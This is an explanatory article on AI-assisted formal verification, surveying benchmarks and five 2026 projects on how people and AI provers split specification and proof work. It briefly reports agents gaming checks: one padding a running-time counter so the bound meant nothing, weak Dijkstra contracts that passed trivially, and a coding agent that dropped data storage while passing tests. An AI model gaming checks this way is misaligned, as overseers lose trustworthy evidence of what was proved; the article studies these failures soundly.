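Repair verified more programs than deletion because deleting a partly correct clause also discards the correct part, but repair took about twice as long. Richer annotations helped less when repair was available. Axioms had no advantage over lemmas on average, and they were the least reliable annotations when used with deletion. About a fifth of the programs verified with that combination were verified in only one run, compared with 8% for basic annotations. The counts include proofs that rely on axioms, although a person would have to read those axioms before trusting the proofs.

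### Helper assertions in Dafny

Dafny proofs can fail even when the contracts and invariants are right, because the solver fails to derive a simple fact. A programmer may have to add "assert 10 % 2 == 0" before Dafny can prove that a primality check rejects 10. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, found that 56% of their 110 Dafny programs needed such assertions or lemmas in addition to contracts and invariants. Many of these were in the test code, so the share of programs that needed them elsewhere was lower.

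The researchers removed all annotations except the assertions that check test results, and asked models to supply the rest. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in parallel and kept the better answer. Without error messages, the two models solved 57.3% of the programs within five attempts. With Dafny's error messages, they solved 98.2% within eight attempts and needed two on average. The two programs they failed to verify were among the hardest, and the experts' solutions for them used four and ten lemmas.

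In a statistical analysis, each additional helper in the expert's solution cut the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 7% for each additional line of code. These figures are averages over several models and settings, including the much weaker GPT-4.

Repair also left behind helpers that the proof didn't need, and the finished programs were 63% longer than the experts' versions. An automatic procedure then tried deleting annotations one by one, keeping each deletion only if the proof still succeeded and took no longer. This left the programs about 11% longer than the experts' versions.

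### Small programs with true goals

Most of these programs are small. The Dafny programs average 23 lines, including tests but not annotations, and the VeriFast programs average 43. None of the tests involved writing an invariant that every system call in a kernel must preserve.

The invariant benchmarks also fix the goal in advance, and the goal is almost always true, so if a proof fails, the tool can keep looking for a better invariant. For the seL4 team, a failed proof could also mean that the code or the specification was wrong. Before testing LimICE, its designers corrected errors in the existing benchmarks. This made the comparison fairer but removed cases in which a tool would have had to detect that the goal was wrong.

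Results depend heavily on the model. With the same repair procedure, GPT-4 solved 34.5% of the Dafny programs and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96.4%. Baseline scores also vary between tests. Clause2Inv solved 38 of the 50 nonlinear problems with DeepSeek V3.2 in Fan and colleagues' test, and 46 with o4-mini in Li and colleagues' test. The second test also differed in other ways, such as counting a problem as solved if any of five runs succeeded. The eight-problem gap is almost as large as LimICE's lead over Clause2Inv.

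The verifier's version also affects which programs can be verified. Fan and colleagues dropped ten of VeriFast's own example programs from their study because they could not verify them with the release they used.

The newest models in these studies' main experiments came out in late 2025, so the low success rates, such as 11.4% for VeriFast functions with loops, are a poor guide to what current models can do. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are far beyond anything these benchmarks measured.

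### When the model also writes the requirement

Papers often use "specification generation" for two tasks with very different risks. One is to infer an invariant from the code to prove a given postcondition. A wrong invariant is harmless because it fails the solver's checks. The other is to infer the postcondition itself. If the code has a bug, the model may write a postcondition that requires the buggy behavior.

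The faulty remove operation from the set example, which deletes only the first copy of a number, shows how this can happen. A model that reads this code might write the postcondition that the array contains one fewer copy of the number than before, if it contained any. The code meets this postcondition, so the proof succeeds and the bug remains.

Faria and colleagues asked their models to do both tasks at once, working from code, comments and tests. Of the 110 contracts, 106 were logically equivalent to the experts' versions. The other four differed from the English description but were consistent with the code. For example, one comment described a function that could return any position at which a value occurs. The code happens to return the first position, and the model's contract required this. That contract would prevent a programmer from later replacing the code with a faster search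 that returns a different position.

The tests provided some protection. Dafny proves a test's assertions from the contract alone, so a test fails if the postcondition is too weak. To catch requirements that are too strong, the researchers added assertions that should not be provable. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3], Dafny should be able to prove that a search for 3 returns position 0 or 3, but not that it returns 0. With such tests, Claude corrected all four contracts. The method depends on the quality of the tests, which someone has to write with the intended behavior in mind.

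Giving the model a formal contract also helps. In the VeriFast study, 114 of 909 outputs had contracts weaker than intended when the requirements were in English. Only two of 1,818 did when the input already contained formal contracts, although the models could change them.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, developed a way to score the second task separately. Their method, COINS, gives a model an English description and a working program for each of 164 small problems and asks for a specification in Rocq. In one problem, the program must sort only the elements at positions divisible by three, counting from 0. A correct specification has three parts:

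- The output contains the same elements as the input.
- Elements at the other positions stay where they were.
- Elements at positions divisible by three are in order.

If a model omitted the first part, its specification would accept [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] as the result for [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10].

COINS tests for such gaps with concrete inputs and outputs. An AI prover first has to show that the specification accepts every correct test case, about 756 per problem. COINS then uses ten wrong outputs per problem, produced by deliberately damaged versions of the program. If the prover can show that the specification accepts any of these, the specification fails.

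The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 problems (28%). But when it served as the prover for specifications written by experts, only 50 of the 164 passed the correct test cases. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the specifications.

The scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. In the CLEVER study, agents judged that Claude had written at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the problems. That study also used newer models, agents with more freedom to revise their work, and a different proof language, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

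Testing against wrong outputs did not change the COINS scores, because every specification that passed all the correct cases also passed this stage. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications were precise. But the stage is lenient, because COINS requires no proof that a specification rejects a wrong output if a model has already judged that it does.

COINS also treats the programs it gives the models as correct, so a model would lose no points for copying a program's behavior into the specification. Researchers would have to pair a correct description with faulty code to measure how often models turn bugs into requirements.

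## How AI verification projects have divided the work

Studies like COINS fix in advance which statements a model has to write. In a project that verifies real software, somebody has to decide which statements people will write, which ones the AI prover may write, and what happens when a proof fails. Five projects from 2026 made these decisions quite differently.

### Locking the contract before the proof

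The strictest rules come from a group at Eindhoven University of Technology. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, describe how the AI agent Claude Code, running Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, verified 37 published algorithms, most of them about graphs. Each verification follows ten steps:

| Steps | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Turns the published algorithm into pseudocode and writes a contract for it | Review the pseudocode, the contract and the agent's reading of any ambiguities |
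| 3–4 | Generates Dafny and Python programs from the pseudocode, and tests the Python version on random inputs | Extend the tools if the pseudocode needs a new construct |
| 5–6 | Writes and tests the loop invariants and termination measures, and plans the lemmas | Monitor progress and sometimes suggest another approach |
| 7–9 | Drafts the proof, repairs it one obligation at a time, then gets the whole file through Dafny | The same |
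| 10 | Saves transcripts of the work | |

The agent drafts the top-level specification, and people only have to approve it. A tool then locks the specification and every definition it depends on, including those in shared libraries. Redefining a term like "sorted" therefore counts as changing the specification and takes effect only if a person confirms it.

Other checks reject axioms and "assume" statements and stop the agent from editing the generated program. The agent may add only ghost code, which has no effect when the program runs. After a failed proof, it can therefore change the intermediate specifications on its own, but it needs a person if the contract or the algorithm is wrong.

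Wesselink and colleagues describe no case in which an approved contract later had to change. This is probably because they chose programs whose contracts use standard mathematical definitions, and left out memory management and other low-level details. Many of seL4's specification changes came from such details, so these 37 algorithms are an easy test of locking contracts after approval.

One contract contains a restriction that users could overlook. The Quickhull algorithm finds the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The verified version assumes that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. Points on a regular grid break this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

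The amount of human review also varied. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many neighboring vertices of a graph as possible, people only selected the problem and monitored progress. The agent developed the contracts, guided by an earlier Isabelle proof, and finished within a day. Locking a contract prevents later changes but can't correct a mistake already in it. Catching such a mistake depends on how carefully somebody reads the contract before approving it.

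### Testing invariants before proving them

In the Eindhoven project, the agent also devised the invariants and lemmas. The counts for the individual algorithms add up to 2,371 lemmas, although the paper's text gives 2,351. Before the agent tries to prove an invariant, a tool runs the Python version of the program on random inputs and applies three tests. The summation program from the section on loop invariants shows how they work:

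- The truth test looks for clauses that are false in a state the program actually reaches. It would reject i < n, because i equals n when the loop ends.
- The induction test looks for counterexamples to induction by taking a state from a real run and changing some of its values. For s ≥ i, the tool could change i = 0, s = 0 to i = −5, s = −5.
- The drop test repeats the induction test with one clause left out. Take the invariant i ≥ 0, s ≥ i and s ≥ −1. Without i ≥ 0, the state i = −5, s = −1 becomes possible, and it leads to i = −4, s = −5, which violates s ≥ i. Leaving out s ≥ −1 makes no difference, so that clause is probably unnecessary.

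These tests can refute an invariant but can't prove one, because random changes may miss the state that breaks it. They mainly keep the agent from trying to prove something false. The agent also runs them on any obligation that still fails after it has tried every way of making the proof easier for the solver. In each of the seven cases Wesselink and colleagues examined this way, the statement was false.

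The hardest of the 37 programs was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test. A graph is triconnected if removing any two vertices leaves it connected. The contract defines the property in roughly these terms, but the algorithm searches the graph depth-first and records how far back up the search tree each part of the graph connects, rather than testing pairs of vertices. To link the algorithm to the contract, the agent needed an invariant about the completeness of the path search, which it revised many times before the invariant was both true and inductive. The finished proof has 370 lemmas and 9,731 lines. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

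That invariant is an intermediate specification, so the agent could revise it as often as necessary without asking anyone. The same freedom helped when Dafny timed out on 36 proof obligations for the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyzes the possible routes through a graph. The agent hid the definitions used in the contracts and invariants from the solver, and revealed each one only in the lemmas that needed it. This removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%, without changing what the contract guarantees.

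People mostly stepped in when the agent stopped making progress. In a related, unfinished project on splitting a graph into its triconnected components, the agent got stuck in a loop proposing new statements. A discussion with its supervisor led to the idea of mapping which statements depend on which. The agent drew the map and began proving statements from the bottom up, with much more success.

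For 19 of the 37 algorithms, the first complete proof came within a day of the pseudocode. Five others took more than 90 days, but these are calendar days and include long periods when work had stalled. The algorithms are well known, so Claude had probably seen many of them in training. Wesselink and colleagues did not compare their results with proofs written by people.

### Theorems from people, lemmas from the prover

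Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, gave their AI provers far less to decide. Their company, Runtime Verification, verified parts of cryptographic software that lets someone confirm the result of a computation without repeating it. Tools translated the Rust code into Lean. Engineers then wrote the theorems, some of which state that the code computes a function from an existing library of cryptographic definitions.

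One of the verified functions decides how far to shrink a problem in the next round of a protocol. In simplified form, it is:

```
step(height, next, final, cap):
    return the smallest of
        height - final
        height - next      (if there is a next)
        cap
```

The engineers stated six theorems about this function. In February 2026, the AI prover Aleph proved two of them: that the result is at most cap, and that it is at most height − final. Aleph also produced three small lemmas, including one that if the code "if a < b then a else b" returns r, then r ≤ b. It identified the assumption that height is greater than final as unnecessary for its proof of the cap bound. The other four theorems were still unproved when the report appeared in May.

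The Lean theorem about height − final is narrower than the engineers' English description of it, because it covers only calls with no next value. The general statement is also true, since the smallest of three numbers is never larger than any one of them, but Aleph did not prove it. Lean would accept either version, so a person has to compare the theorem with the description to notice the difference.

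Klaus and colleagues found that people still had to find loop invariants, select library lemmas for difficult algebra, and decide what to assume about external code. They regard the last as a design decision that proof search cannot settle. Their evidence is thin, with only two theorems and some informal experiments, and the part about invariants was soon dated. By November, the agent in Eindhoven was finding invariants for much harder loops.

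Another limitation came from the translation tools, not the AI. The tools could not handle some of the production code, so the engineers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler Rust program and verified that instead. The theorem therefore applies to the production code only if the two programs behave alike. The engineers are confident that the programs do, but users have to rely on that judgment as well as the proof.

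### Tests and standards as specifications

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem avoided writing a new specification for each program by using tests that already existed. They chose 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. A typical fuzz test is only a few lines long:

```
test(data):
    document := parse(data)
    free(document)
```

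A fuzzer runs this test on a huge number of generated inputs and reports any crash. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, EconoTimes reports, the compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The project proved this for 239 such tests.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, a tool automatically converted tests into formal specifications and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. To know what the proofs guarantee, people need to read only the tests, the rule that turns a test into a theorem, and the model of the machine. The rule is the same for every library, so one careful review covers all 239 theorems.

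The proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs. Deciding whether to change the code or the specification was easy here, because almost nobody wants a program to crash. The decision is harder when an assertion fails, because the programmer may have written the wrong assertion.

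The weakness of this approach is that a program can run without crashing and still be useless. If `parse` returned an empty document for every input, it would pass the test above and satisfy the theorem. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed all its tests, evidently because none checked that the data was still there. A proof based on the same tests could have the same gap.

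A published standard makes a stronger specification because it describes the correct output. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. An empty result would not satisfy that theorem. But the standard is written in English, so someone has to translate it into formulas, and the translation can be wrong. The Fermat project avoided this step because Anthropic could compare its theorem with a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

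### Old bugs as a test of the Signal proofs

An encrypted messenger has to keep messages secret as well as avoid crashing. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the level of machine instructions. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and the work took four weeks.

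According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small compiled program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole messenger. Like the choice of a fuzz test, the choice of this program is part of the top-level specification, because it determines which code the guarantees apply to. A proof of secrecy also has to assume that encryption methods like Signal's are hard to break, because nobody has proved it.

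DeepMind's own summary puts the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, Schock at more than six million, and EconoTimes at about 6.5 million. They may be counting different files, but none of them explains the difference. The size affects estimates of how much people had to review, which Schock puts at about 1% of the codebase. If this means 1% of the Lean lines, people had to review about 30,000 to 65,000 lines, or 6 to 13 times as many as there are in the specifications for AutoCLRS, the collection of textbook algorithms that Swamy's agents verified.

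The team also tested the system by taking a separate copy of the code and reintroducing two bugs that Signal had already fixed. Both times, the agents produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is far more informative than a failed proof, which could be due to a weak prover or a missing invariant. The result also shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude those two bugs.

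In this test the team knew the code was at fault because Signal's programmers had already decided that the old behavior was a bug. For a new discovery, somebody would have to decide whether the behavior was a bug. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that DeepMind has published the verification files, so outsiders can at least check what the team asked for.

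### Correcting the specification as the proofs arrive

Nobody settled the specifications for AutoCLRS in advance. Swamy began with a one-line prompt asking an agent to pick algorithms from a standard textbook and verify them. The agent chose about 50 and quickly produced around 10,000 lines of code and proofs, and Swamy then had to find out what it had proved.

For Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the answer at first was almost nothing. The contract went through several versions, and the table shows the main requirement on the computed distances in four of them:

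| Version | Requirement | A wrong program that also meets it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The distance from the starting point to itself is at most 0 | One that sets this distance to 0 and fills in the others at random |
| Intermediate | If an extra output called `tri_result` is true, no single edge offers a shortcut | One that always sets `tri_result` to false |
| Later | Each distance is at most the length of the shortest path | One that reports 0 everywhere |
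| Final | Each distance equals the length of the shortest path | None |

The code met its contract each time, so the proof checker reported no errors. Swamy gave feedback on these specifications about a dozen times, and the files for this one algorithm went through 46 commits. AI agents also reviewed the specifications in several rounds but missed the pointless `tri_result`, which Swamy spotted.

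The proofs about running time had a similar problem. Swamy told the agents to add a counter to each program and prove a limit on its final value. In some early versions, the agent added a large number to the counter at the end instead of counting the steps as they happened, so the limit had nothing to do with how long the program ran.

Some lemmas made the review easier. The final contract for Dijkstra's algorithm relies on the recursive function sp_dist, whose definition is tedious to check. The agent proved that no path is shorter than the distance sp_dist returns and that some path has exactly that length. Anyone who trusts the proof checker can read these two statements instead of the function's body, but still has to read the definitions of a path and its length. The theorem would be just as valid without these lemmas.

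Better tools also reduced reviewing. The verification language Pulse originally had no way to prove that a loop stops, so reviewers had to consider whether loops stopped themselves. One of Swamy's colleagues added one, and the agents then used it for nearly every loop in the collection.

Much of the collection still needs review. For example, Kruskal's algorithm should find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, but the project's catalog lists only the guarantee that the result is a forest, meaning a set of edges without cycles. An empty set would also satisfy that guarantee. The actual specification may be stronger, since an AI wrote the catalog and Swamy warns readers not to rely on it too much. Swamy has asked outside experts to help with the review, and agents have tried to fix the problems that some of them have already reported.

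Swamy thinks it might have been better to agree on the specifications before letting the agents write code and proofs. The Eindhoven group worked in roughly that way. Both projects verified Dijkstra's algorithm, and the Eindhoven group's first complete proof took a day and was 456 lines long. But Swamy used an older model, Opus 4.6, and also asked for a proof about running time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order of work mattered.

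### The cost of each arrangement

When a specification is locked, most of the reviewer's attention is needed before the proof begins. After that, part of the work has to wait for a person's decision on each change. These delays would be minor for textbook algorithms but substantial for an operating system, since a lock on seL4's abstract specification would have led to about 300 change requests. A reviewer who receives that many may start approving them without much thought. It would help if every request included the input that made the proof fail and described what users would lose.

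The main danger is that the reviewer approves a contract that is too weak, because the proof will then succeed and the lock will preserve the mistake.

Taking the specification from existing tests takes much less work for each program, and it is the only one of these approaches that has so far covered more than a hundred libraries. Its weakness is that the programmers wrote the tests for another purpose. A programmer who left a function out of a fuzz test because it was awkward to test could not have known that a formal guarantee would later leave it out too.

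Developing the specification together with the agents takes the most expert time. If each of the 50 algorithms in AutoCLRS needed as much feedback as Dijkstra's, Swamy would have to comment about 600 times. Every revision can also invalidate an earlier review. The contract may also end up requiring whatever the agent managed to prove, because the reviewer always starts from the agent's latest version. But this approach suits projects such as xv6, where people discovered what to ask for only after early attempts had failed.

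Projects can combine these approaches. A team could develop a specification with an agent, check it against existing tests and standards, and lock it once changes become rare. The Eindhoven workflow already does this on a small scale, because the agent suggests how to resolve ambiguities in the published algorithm and a person reviews its suggestions before the lock.

A project that aims only to find bugs can also do without an agreed specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize another piece of Anthropic's software. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. Programmers can judge each fix on its own merits, so it matters little that an AI devised both the model and the properties. But the exercise doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct, because nobody had decided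 what the code should do.

### What the formulas leave out

Even with a locked specification, there may be several ways to repair the code. Suppose a parser copies each name in a file into a block of 100 bytes, and the proof that it never crashes fails for a name of 101 bytes. At least three changes to the code would make the proof succeed:

| Repair | What happens to a file with a 101-byte name |
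|---|---|
| Reserve as much memory as the name needs | The program reads the file correctly |
| Reject names longer than 100 bytes | The program refuses the file |
| Keep only the first 100 bytes | The program reads the file but may confuse two names that differ only at the end |

The failed proof obligation shows only that 101 is greater than 100. An AI prover given nothing else can't determine whether the file format allows such long names, whether users already have files that contain them, or whether the device has memory to spare. It also can't determine what the rest of the program does with a rejected file, which might range from showing an error message to shutting down a server. A programmer would look up most of this in the format's standard, the calling code and old bug reports, and ask a colleague about the rest.

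Changing the specification requires the same kind of knowledge. The proof of Quickhull may need the points to be in general position, but only somebody who knows where the points come from can judge whether this condition is acceptable. It will usually hold for measurements with many decimal places, but will fail very often for pixels in an image.

In its work on the `step` function, Aleph could detect that one assumption was unnecessary because the proof worked without it. Logic alone could not show that a theorem covered too few cases, since the narrow theorem and the general one are both true, and only the engineers' description shows which one they wanted.

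Agents like Claude Code can do better because they can read comments, documentation and tests as well as formulas, as Claude did with the English descriptions of the faulty CLEVER and VERINA problems. But documentation often doesn't cover unusual inputs, which are the ones a failed proof tends to expose. The agent should then ask what the program is meant to do, so the project needs someone who can answer.

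### The five projects compared

| Project | Top-level specification | Intermediate specifications | After a failed proof | What people reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven, 37 algorithms | The agent drafted it, people approved it, and a tool locked it | The agent wrote them, with occasional suggestions from people | The agent revised invariants, lemmas and the structure of the proof; changes to the contract needed approval | Pseudocode, interpretations and contracts, though apparently with little involvement for Edmonds' algorithm |
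| Runtime Verification, Rust cryptography | Engineers wrote it, partly from existing definitions | Engineers found the loop invariants; Aleph found small lemmas | Four theorems about `step` stayed open for another attempt | Engineers designed the specifications themselves |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 123 libraries | A tool converted existing fuzz tests | Claude | Claude prepared fixes for the code | No detailed account; users need to check the tests, the conversion rule and the machine model |
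| Google DeepMind, Signal | Human experts chose the security properties | AI agents | For two reintroduced bugs, the agents proved the code insecure | About 1% of the codebase |
| Microsoft, AutoCLRS | Agents wrote it, and Swamy had them revise it repeatedly | Agents | Agents kept revising with the verifier's feedback; weak contracts came to light through review, because their proofs succeeded | Specifications, in a review that is still going on |
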